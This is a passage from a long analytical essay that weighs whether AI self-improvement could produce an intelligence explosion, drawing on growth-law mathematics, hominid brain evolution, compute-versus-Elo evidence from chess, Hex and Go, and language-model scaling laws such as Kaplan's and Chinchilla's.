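The calculation is inconsistent with its own starting point. It assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 1, but the team had intelligence 1 and built a mind of intelligence 2. If the calculation is adjusted to match the team's success, the machine can build a mind of intelligence 2 × 1.41, or 2.83, which is 41 percent more intelligent than itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern makes the simpler objection that the machine could produce a successor exactly as intelligent as itself, with almost no effort, by copying itself.

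Naam's second post includes a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, which starts from the better assumption that a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. The chart showed runaway growth when the difficulty of designing a mind rose in proportion to intelligence. In every other case Baumbart tried, intelligence levelled off. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents runaway growth.

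Under the simplest rule that fits this description, each machine has the same amount of time and starts its design from scratch. If difficulty rises as the square of intelligence, successive minds have intelligences of 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching a limit of 4. If it rises as the cube, the limit is about 2.8. But if it rises as intelligence to the power 1.1, which is also non-linear, the limit is 2,048 times the intelligence of the original team. Gwern makes the general point that improvement can matter even if it eventually stops, as long as it stops well above the human level.

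### What happens when work accumulates

Levelling off also depends on the assumption that every machine has the same fixed budget and inherits nothing from earlier work. But a capable agent can acquire more resources, as Gwern points out. Even on fixed hardware, a designer can work for longer and build on earlier results. The following derivation of what happens in that case is not Naam's or Gwern's.

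Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes a total amount of work W equal to I^p, and that all work since the beginning counts towards it. A machine of intelligence I works at a rate equal to I, in suitable units. So dW/dt = I. Since W = I^p, it is also true that dW/dt = p × I^(p−1) × dI/dt. Setting the two equal gives

dI/dt = I^(2−p) / p.

Each doubling of intelligence therefore takes 2^(p−1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year.

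| Power p in the difficulty law | How intelligence grows | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for a 1,024-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Without limit in a finite time | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | Exponentially | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | As the square of time | 23 years | 75 years |
| 2 | Linearly | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 3 | As the square root of time | 262,144 years | About 350,000 years |

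Intelligence never levels off in any of these cases. Even if difficulty rises exponentially, intelligence keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of time. So these models have no ceiling like the one Naam described, but his doubts about an explosion still hold for a single designer on fixed hardware. If difficulty rises as the square of intelligence, the machine improves at a constant speed.

The machine in Felten's post for Princeton CITP, which improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, doesn't explode either. Its intelligence after time T is roughly T log T. The slope of T log T is log T + 1, and the logarithm of T log T is log T + log log T. For large T both are close to log T, so the growth rate matches the logarithm of intelligence.

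A machine with an intelligence of one million therefore improves only twice as fast as a machine with an intelligence of one thousand. With exponential growth, the smarter machine would improve a thousand times as fast. Felten chose the logarithm by analogy with the straight-line rise in chess ratings. He admitted that nobody could be sure machine design works the same way, but he put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. That is a fair reply to Good's use of "unquestionably", but it is not evidence that the logarithm is the right curve.

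### The growth law economists use

Naam and Felten both treated the designer as one mind. Economists usually model research as the work of many people, using a law that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI as

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The power λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent. The power β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth rate keeps falling.

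If β is above zero, a workforce of constant size can't sustain exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of past centuries to exponential growth in the population, and therefore in the number of researchers.

AI could increase research effort without any more people. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A is algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the law gives

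dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, this rate increases if λ/β is above one, stays constant if the ratio is one, which makes growth exponential, and falls if the ratio is below one.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. If β is 0.8, the ratio is 0.75, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 percent. Each improvement is harder to find than the last in both cases, so that fact alone does not determine whether progress will speed up. An older essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, compares intelligence to a searchlight. An explosion requires each increase in intelligence to extend the beam by more than the distance to the next discovery has grown.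 The essay considers this unlikely but offers no measurements, and current estimates of λ/β are too uncertain to show whether the ratio is above or below one.

The derivation in the previous section is the special case of this law in which no work is duplicated, so λ is 1 and β takes the place of p. Naam's square law then gives a ratio of one half, well below the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

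### Where the growth law can mislead

In this version of the law, A measures how efficiently AI does research, not how intelligent it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the result a labour explosion because the number of workers multiplies. The law treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

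In Tadepalli's own model, therefore, acceleration sustains itself only if the computation needed to run AI falls fast enough and AI also takes over new research tasks fast enough. If only the first happens, progress is limited by how quickly people can do the tasks that AI can't. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the fixed stock of computers has to be divided among them, leaving less computation for each.

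Walsh doubted that better AI would produce better AI research at all. He argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it, and gave deep learning as an example. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made all the improvements to the learning algorithms. That was a fair description of 2016. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that AI systems have since found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, written code for their successors and run experiments to improve other models. Walsh's distinction still matters for the growth law, because research effort may rise more slowly than AI's ability at other tasks.

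The law also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates why this matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and the reaction needed them to keep going, so it took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky similarly asks how much extra thinking a machine gets from the thinking it uses to improve itself, and how soon.

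In the equations, a ratio above one makes A reach infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can't happen if every round of improvement takes some minimum time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would double the speed of computers in two years. Working twice as fast, they would then need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after the fifth one, and speed then grows exponentially, doubling once a month, which is still extremely fast.

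Laws of this kind can also stop applying. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population figures in 1960. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper, and the world had a little over eight billion people when that date passed last month.

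### What brains and evolution show

Nobody has watched a machine redesign itself repeatedly, so both sides have looked for evidence in human evolution. Yudkowsky argues that evolution readily improved the brains of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. By his figures, *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million years after that. If each step had been ten times harder than the last, the second should have taken far longer than the first.

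Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky infers that going from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence didn't take a hundredfold increase in hardware, even including any extra hardware that better algorithms needed. This is evidence against the view that every fixed gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in computing power.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which could otherwise have gone to muscles or the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and free that energy for other uses. Hominid brains grew instead, so the extra brain tissue must have been worth the energy it used. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to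 spend more on light.

Natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved. If its effort was steady and intelligence rose steadily, the total effort needed rose in proportion to intelligence, so the power p in the difficulty law is about 1. In that case, a designer that improved along with its designs would progress exponentially.

The weak point is the assumption that selection pressure stayed constant. Selection probably favoured intelligence more strongly as hominids came to depend on it more. If total selection for intelligence quadrupled while intelligence doubled, p would be 2, and the same fossils would fit Naam's view. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably intensified, but argues that this can explain only so much of the record. A mutation that improves survival and reproduction by 3 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a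 population. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. If the benefits of new mutations had become tiny, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

That limit applies to reproductive success, not directly to intelligence. A slightly cleverer person might have far more children by outwitting rivals or attracting mates. Such large rewards for small gains would have kept intelligence evolving even as those gains became harder to find. Yudkowsky recognises this possibility but thinks that inferring diminishing returns from the evidence requires a strained reading.

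Comparisons between living species look less favourable. Gwern notes that the star-nosed mole has 131 million neurons and the house mouse 71 million, but the mole doesn't seem twice as intelligent. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. According to the Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad makes a similar point about computers. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. These comparisons suggest that more hardware alone brings poor returns. Yudkowsky could accept that, since he attributes most of the difference between people and chimpanzees to better algorithms.

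In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of improving a brain in isolation. He argued that all intelligence is specialised, and that a human brain, which suits a human body and culture, might not survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus. He added that children who grow up in the wild never develop ordinary human intelligence. If much of a person's intelligence comes from body and culture, a better brain would not be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

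Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. He argued that human intelligence is far more general than an octopus's, because people have walked on the Moon, an environment evolution never prepared them for. In his view, children depend on culture because they have nearly always had it, so evolution had no reason to make them manage without it. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed thousands of years of human Go knowledge after playing against itself for three days.

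Go is an easy case, though, because its rules are exact and every game ends with a clear result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that AI progress may level off in fields where answers can't be scored so clearly. Chollet's argument therefore supports the prediction of uneven or slower progress better than it supports the claim that an explosion is impossible.

Hominid brains became much more intelligent without growing a hundredfold, so not every large gain in intelligence requires a hundredfold increase in brain size. But this history doesn't give a value for p, because nobody knows how much selection each step took, and there is no scale for measuring how much intelligence each step added. The evolutionary record also ends with humans, so it contains no direct evidence about how hard it is to design anything smarter.

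Designing smarter minds may be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. Evolution has to reach every design through small steps that each bring an advantage, which is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things. Yudkowsky therefore treats the difficulty evolution faced as an upper limit on the difficulty engineers will face, though he concedes that evolution had a head start of many millions of years.

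The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so they would find that evolution had produced it on their planet whether that outcome is common or extremely rare. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that the task was easy.

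## How computation buys playing strength in chess and other games

In board games, researchers can measure both a program's playing strength and the computation it uses. They can have two programs play each other many times and calculate the difference between their Elo ratings from the results, so nobody has to judge the quality of individual moves. They can also vary only the compute, for example by giving one copy of a program twice as much computing time as another.

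### A straight line and its inputs

Felten's chess graph for Princeton CITP shows computers' playing strength rising in a straight line from the 1980s, by about 50 Elo points a year, while computing power grew by about 60 percent a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which uses a Swedish rating list for 1984 to 2018, also found mostly regular progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary improvement.

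Felten plotted playing strength against time, while *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) plotted it against computing power. Among 31 chess programs, a tenfold increase in positions examined per second was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Among 104 Go programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points. IBM's engineers had used a similar figure, 200 points, when they planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

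At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, a program needs about 660 times as much compute to go from 2200, the usual threshold for a chess master, to 2882, the highest rating any person had reached by the time of the study. The compute that chess programs used grew by 38 percent a year, fast enough to cover that range in 20 years.

The computation needed to play better grows exponentially because each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions a chess program must examine. If each player always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead requires examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead requires a million. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes early experiments in which Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found that each extra move of depth added about 200 Elo points. A search that skips only provably irrelevant moves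 examines about six times as many positions for each extra move. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 260 points for ten times the compute, close to what Neil Thompson and colleagues measured decades later.

That slope includes gains from better software as well as faster hardware, however, because later programs had both. By Felten's figures, if hardware alone had produced 50 points a year while growing by 60 percent a year, each tenfold increase in hardware would have added 245 points, but Felten said that algorithms had improved at a similar rate.

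Thompson and colleagues report that compute explains 88 percent of the variation in chess strength and 49 percent in Go. They argue that the relation is causal, citing direct tests by engineers. Weather forecasters, for instance, run a model for twice as long to see how well it would do on a computer twice as fast. Such tests show that compute helps, but not that it produced 88 percent of the historical gain in chess.

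The same study found logarithmic returns outside games. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts, which fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. At the oil company BP, a tenfold increase was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that struck oil. But that figure depends on a large correction for the depletion of easy sites, which lowered the success rate at a fixed level of compute by 14 points a year. The result for predicting protein shapes is based on only five programs.

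### Training experiments

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, using the same algorithm for all of them. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

Jones trained the models with the AlphaZero method, in which a neural network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network learns from games it plays against itself using the search. He varied the network size, the length of training and the board size, which ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. The best matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

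With very little training compute, the models played no better than at random. Past a threshold, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until play was perfect. Adding one row and column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9-by-9 board needed roughly 100,000 times as much as a 3-by-3 board. Ratings rose smoothly, and Jones could predict the curves for large boards from those for small ones.

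Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time (a slope of 500 points gives 70 percent). The same odds arise in a much simpler game, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Learning Hex may be similar, with each model collecting strategies in proportion to its compute, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

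A program can also use compute to search during play. On the 9-by-9 board, a model with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search, and one with a hundred times the training compute needed less than a two-hundredth. This trade-off ends once the search is down to a single position. Because training happens once but search happens at every move, extra training is most useful for a program that will play many games. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

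In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They rated 1,326 players of Connect Four and 714 of Pentago. In both games, the best achievable rating rose by about 220 points per tenfold increase in training compute, even though a Pentago player can have 288 possible moves and a Connect Four player has at most seven.

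| Game | Compute that varied | Elo points per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | Search during play, with software also changing | 242 | 60% |
| Go, since 1990 (Thompson and colleagues) | Computing power during play, with software also changing | 246 | 60% |
| Hex (Jones) | Training | About 500 | 70% |
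| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | Training | 220 | 59% |

Nobody has explained why playing strength rises with compute more than twice as steeply in Hex as in the other games. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause may be differences between the games themselves, or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider. If strength is measured by exponentiated Elo, it grows slightly faster than compute in Hex, so returns increase, but only a little faster than the square root of compute in Connect Four, so returns diminish.

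These slopes also apply only if the network is the right size for the compute budget. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best network size grew about fourfold with a tenfold increase in compute. Continuing to train the same small network gives much poorer returns, because its improvement tapers off. Neumann and Gros did not test their law on Go or chess, but they calculated that if it held for those games, DeepMind could have made the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero up to 100 times larger and got stronger players from the same training compute.

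More compute can make a player worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that ratings in checkers and in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, rose with network size and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the limit of perfect play did not cause the decline.

Returns may diminish because some positions occur much more often than others. In Connect Four and Pentago, the hundredth most common position occurs roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one, and networks learn the common positions best. Further training therefore mostly improves play in positions that come up less and less often. In checkers and Oware, many different games reach the same few endings, so late positions are unusually common. The largest networks got better at these and worse at the early positions that matter more.

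### Old programs on new machines

Chess programs from different decades can play each other on any hardware, so researchers can separate progress in software from progress in hardware. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes a test of Stockfish 8, a recent version of one of the strongest chess programs. Hippke limited the number of positions it could search, to imitate older and slower machines. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on the equivalent of a 1994 desktop computer. Deep Blue needed 480 specialised chess chips to beat him in 1997.

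Hippke estimated that better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrank on the slowest machines, where no program can search much, so some of the software progress consists of better ways to use powerful computers.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments that would help answer the question. Hippke responded in July 2021 with *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at chess. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one.

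An eightfold increase in compute gained the old version of Stockfish 189 Elo points. The new version was 379 points stronger than the old one on an independent rating list and 631 points stronger in Stockfish's own tests, because matches between versions of the same program exaggerate differences. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that hardware accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the progress and software for the rest.

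But the gaps already compare the two versions on equal hardware, so the 189 points must be added to them. With this correction, hardware's share is 23 to 33 percent. Measured in doublings of compute, its share is 38 percent, because hardware contributed three doublings and software was worth five. Hippke tested only very fast games, and the split could differ at slower speeds or in earlier decades. Still, most of the recent progress came from software, and a graph of strength against compute would not show this.

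Regan also reports a match in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times faster.

Programmers also found rules of thumb for searching unpromising moves less deeply. Each extra move of depth had multiplied the work by about six, and these rules cut that factor to less than two. Ten times the compute adds 1.3 moves of depth at a factor of six, and 3.3 at a factor of two. The deeper search is less reliable, because the program may overlook a good move that it judged unpromising, but in practice the gain outweighs the risk.

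### The ceiling of perfect play

Even on the Elo scale, chess programs eventually gain less from each doubling of computation. Ken Thompson's later experiments with Belle showed diminishing returns beyond a search depth of seven moves. In tests of Houdini 3, a program from the early 2010s, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 Elo points, while doubling it from about two million to four million added 79.

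Part of the reason is that nobody can play better than perfectly. In Connect Four, where a solver program can find the best move in every position, ratings rise steadily with compute until they level off within ten points of the solver's. Nobody has solved chess, but almost all experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and draws limit how far a perfect player's rating can rise above its opponents'.

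In a piece for Princeton CITP, Felten explained the limit on chess ratings with an imaginary player who averages one mistake every two games. At least half of that player's games have no mistakes, and those are draws even against a perfect opponent. A draw counts as half a point, so the player scores at least 25 percent, and a perfect player would be rated at most about 200 Elo points higher.

Even rare draws against a perfect player would imply a limit on chess ratings. *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012) considers a world champion who draws two of a hundred games against a perfect player and loses the rest. That is a score of 1 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 800 points. If the champion is rated 2800, the highest possible rating would be about 3600.

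Felten took the figure of 3600 from research by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. In early 2018, Felten put Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, and expected ratings to level off within a few years. AlphaZero's rating was uncertain. The program had beaten Stockfish in a match, but *Truth from Zero* (2017) points out that Stockfish had to play without its opening book and with little memory, and still drew almost three quarters of the games.

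Ratings have not levelled off on that schedule. In July 2021, Stockfish 14 was rated 3745 on one list of fast games, while Thompson and colleagues cite 3547 for the best program that month. Lists differ because they use different time limits and opponents, so a rating above 3600 on one list does not refute Regan's estimate.

Stockfish's continued improvement is better evidence. The developers reported gains of up to 46 points each for Stockfish 17 and 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, all measured against the previous major version. If their tests overstate the gains as much as they did between versions 3 and 13, the three releases together added about 80 points. Stockfish 17 could also analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality, a gain that doesn't depend on any rating scale.

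Regan has since widened his estimate of the ceiling to a range of 3500 to 4000, in notes for a University at Buffalo seminar, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He thinks Stockfish 17 could plausibly score 25 percent against any opponent, which would put the ceiling no higher than the 3800s. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argues for about 4000 in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), reasoning that a player of that strength could always steer the game to a draw.

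All these figures are extrapolations. Regan estimates the ceiling by measuring how the quality of people's moves improves with their rating and extending the trend to perfect play. Extending the average size of their errors to zero gives a rating of about 3200, which programs have already passed. He gets more than 5000 if he instead extends the share of moves that match the computer's first choice to 100 percent. He warns that his method can't reliably distinguish players above about 3100. The ceiling certainly exists, but Felten's forecast depended on knowing it to within about 100 points.

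### What games leave out

Games have exact rules and clear results, and a program can generate unlimited training data by playing against itself. Running a business or discovering a drug offers none of these advantages, so added computation may improve performance less there than in games. Games also have a limit that most other work lacks, because no player can do better than perfect play. A chess program that stops improving may have little left to learn about chess, so its plateau is weak evidence of a limit on intelligence.

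Games also can't show how much an ability is worth. When a reader suggested that cheap copies of a near-perfect player would amount to an intelligence explosion, Felten replied that they would make very little difference to human life. Chess programs don't write better chess programs, so their history provides no test of self-improvement.

Games show how far a field can get despite logarithmic returns. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that, by the Swedish list, the best program passed the highest human rating in 2006, about 49 years after computers were at beginner level. By 2021, the best program was 665 points above the human record, a lead that implies an expected score of about 98 percent. This progress did not require exponentially growing budgets. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for computer chess peaked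 with Deep Blue and then fell, because computing power became cheaper faster than programs needed more of it.

Go was much harder for computers than chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

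## How much computation and data language models need to improve

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and researchers score them on how well they predict such text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 5 percent gives a loss of about 3, 22 percent gives about 1.5, and 100 percent gives zero. A model's loss is the average of these token losses over a large body of text.

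In a scaling experiment, researchers train many models with different numbers of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and different amounts of training text. They plot each model's final loss, fit a curve and extend it to models that are too expensive to train more than once. Compute is easy to estimate because training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to correct the parameters.

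### The curves of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ran a large experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed a power law in that resource.

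| Scarce resource | Loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% lower loss |
| Tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% lower loss |
| Compute (C, in petaflop-days) | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% lower loss |

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The returns to added computation are small, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the scaling law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so experiments that used little computation could predict how a model that used far more would perform.

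Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found instead that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The results differed partly because Kaplan's team at OpenAI had used the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they had to be. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, later reproduced much of the disagreement with tiny two-layer models, just by changing whether they counted the parameters that store the vocabulary.

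DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

They summarised their experiments in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model with unlimited training text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training text. For Chinchilla, the three terms are about 1.69, 0.09 and 0.14, for a total loss of 1.92.

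The constants were wrong because DeepMind's team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, and they imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

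### A million times the compute, or ninety

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord used the 2020 exponent to calculate how much more compute is needed to reduce loss. If loss varies as compute to the power −0.05, halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. On the OpenAI graph, loss likewise falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop-days.

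That halving took little compute, because a tenth of a petaflop-day is about two and a half hours of work for one modern AI chip. By the same law, the next halving, from 3 to 1.5, would take nearly half of Ord's figure for GPT-4's compute. The one after that would take more than 400,000 times GPT-4's compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord called this a pretty bad scaling relationship, even though it holds over many orders of magnitude.

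In Hoffmann's formula, only the part of the loss above a floor of 1.69 can be halved, so Chinchilla's total loss of 1.92 can't fall to 0.96. The reducible part is the sum of A/N^0.34 and B/D^0.28, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of training text. Halving both terms takes a model 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as large and 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much text. Compute is proportional to size times text, so it must rise about 91-fold. The unrounded exponents give an 88-fold increase, and the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues give 49-fold.

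The 2020 law's figure of a million times the compute is for halving the whole loss, while Chinchilla's figure of 90 times is for halving only the reducible loss. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.23 out of 1.92, so halving it lowers the whole loss by just 6 percent. The 2020 law predicts that 90 times the compute would lower the whole loss by 20 percent, even though its exponent is smaller than Chinchilla's.

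Halving the loss is also an arbitrary unit of progress. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises twentyfold, from 0.25 percent to 5 percent. Ord measures accuracy as the inverse of the loss, so on his scale accuracy only doubles.

### Whether the curve bends towards a floor

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. In Hoffmann's Chinchilla paper, the graph of the lowest loss at each level of compute flattens slightly as compute grows. Ord concludes that the resources needed for higher quality grow even faster than a power law, which makes the diminishing returns worse than they appeared before that paper.

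Barkeshli and colleagues would expect the same bend for a different reason. If loss approaches a floor above zero, the graph of total loss bends even when the part above the floor follows a perfect power law. The OpenAI team also wrote in 2020 that loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

Most of the disagreement between the exponents comes from whether a study accounts for a floor, the part of the loss that cannot be reduced. The slope of the whole loss equals the exponent of the reducible part multiplied by that part's share of the loss. If a third of the loss is reducible, Hoffmann's exponent of about 0.155 gives a slope of about 0.05, which is the 2020 figure. At Chinchilla's scale only 12 percent is reducible, so the slope is about 0.02. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues surveyed the literature in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) and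 found that nearly all studies that leave out the floor report about 0.05.

GPT-4 provides the best evidence for a floor on loss. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Ferbach and colleagues read the points off OpenAI's graph, which covers ten orders of magnitude of compute. They found that a plain power law explained 96 percent of the variation in loss, while one with a floor explained 99.99 percent.

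Nobody knows where the floor is, though. Ferbach and colleagues also trained their own models, with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A single power law fitted to the results put the floor at 1.05. The sum of two power laws, one steep and one shallow, fitted better and put it at 0.11. The second figure is hard to believe for ordinary writing, because it implies that an ideal reader would typically give the correct next token a probability of 90 percent. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied Hoffmann's formula to models of particle-physics data, and that fit could not locate the floor either, although the task must have one.

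The table compares these fits. All the floors except GPT-4's are in units of −ln p per token. The floors are only roughly comparable because the fits use different texts and tokens.

| Fit | Floor | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | None | 0.050 | 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | 88 times |
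| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| GPT-4's graph, read by Ferbach and colleagues | 0.92 bits per word | 0.120 | About 320 times |
| Ferbach and colleagues, one power law | 1.05 | 0.074 | About 12,000 times |
| Ferbach and colleagues, two power laws | 0.11 | 0.21 and 0.03 | 27 times for the steep part, 10 billion for the shallow part |

A loss curve that falls quickly toward a high floor can look almost the same, over the range that researchers have measured, as one that falls slowly toward a low floor. If the floor is high, developers have little average loss left to remove, whereas if it is low, they have a lot left but removing it is extremely expensive. The largest models in Ferbach's experiment used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the experiment can't show which curve holds for today's biggest models. Five training methods had nearly the same exponents,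 which fits Ord's view that better algorithms change only the constant.

There is a strong case that a language model's loss has a floor above zero, which answers part of Ord's complaint. If text is partly unpredictable, no person or model could eliminate that part of the loss, so it shouldn't count as a failure of the model. But the Chinchilla data imply that each halving of the loss above this floor still takes 50 to 90 times as much compute, which is a severely diminishing return.

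### Why the exponents are small

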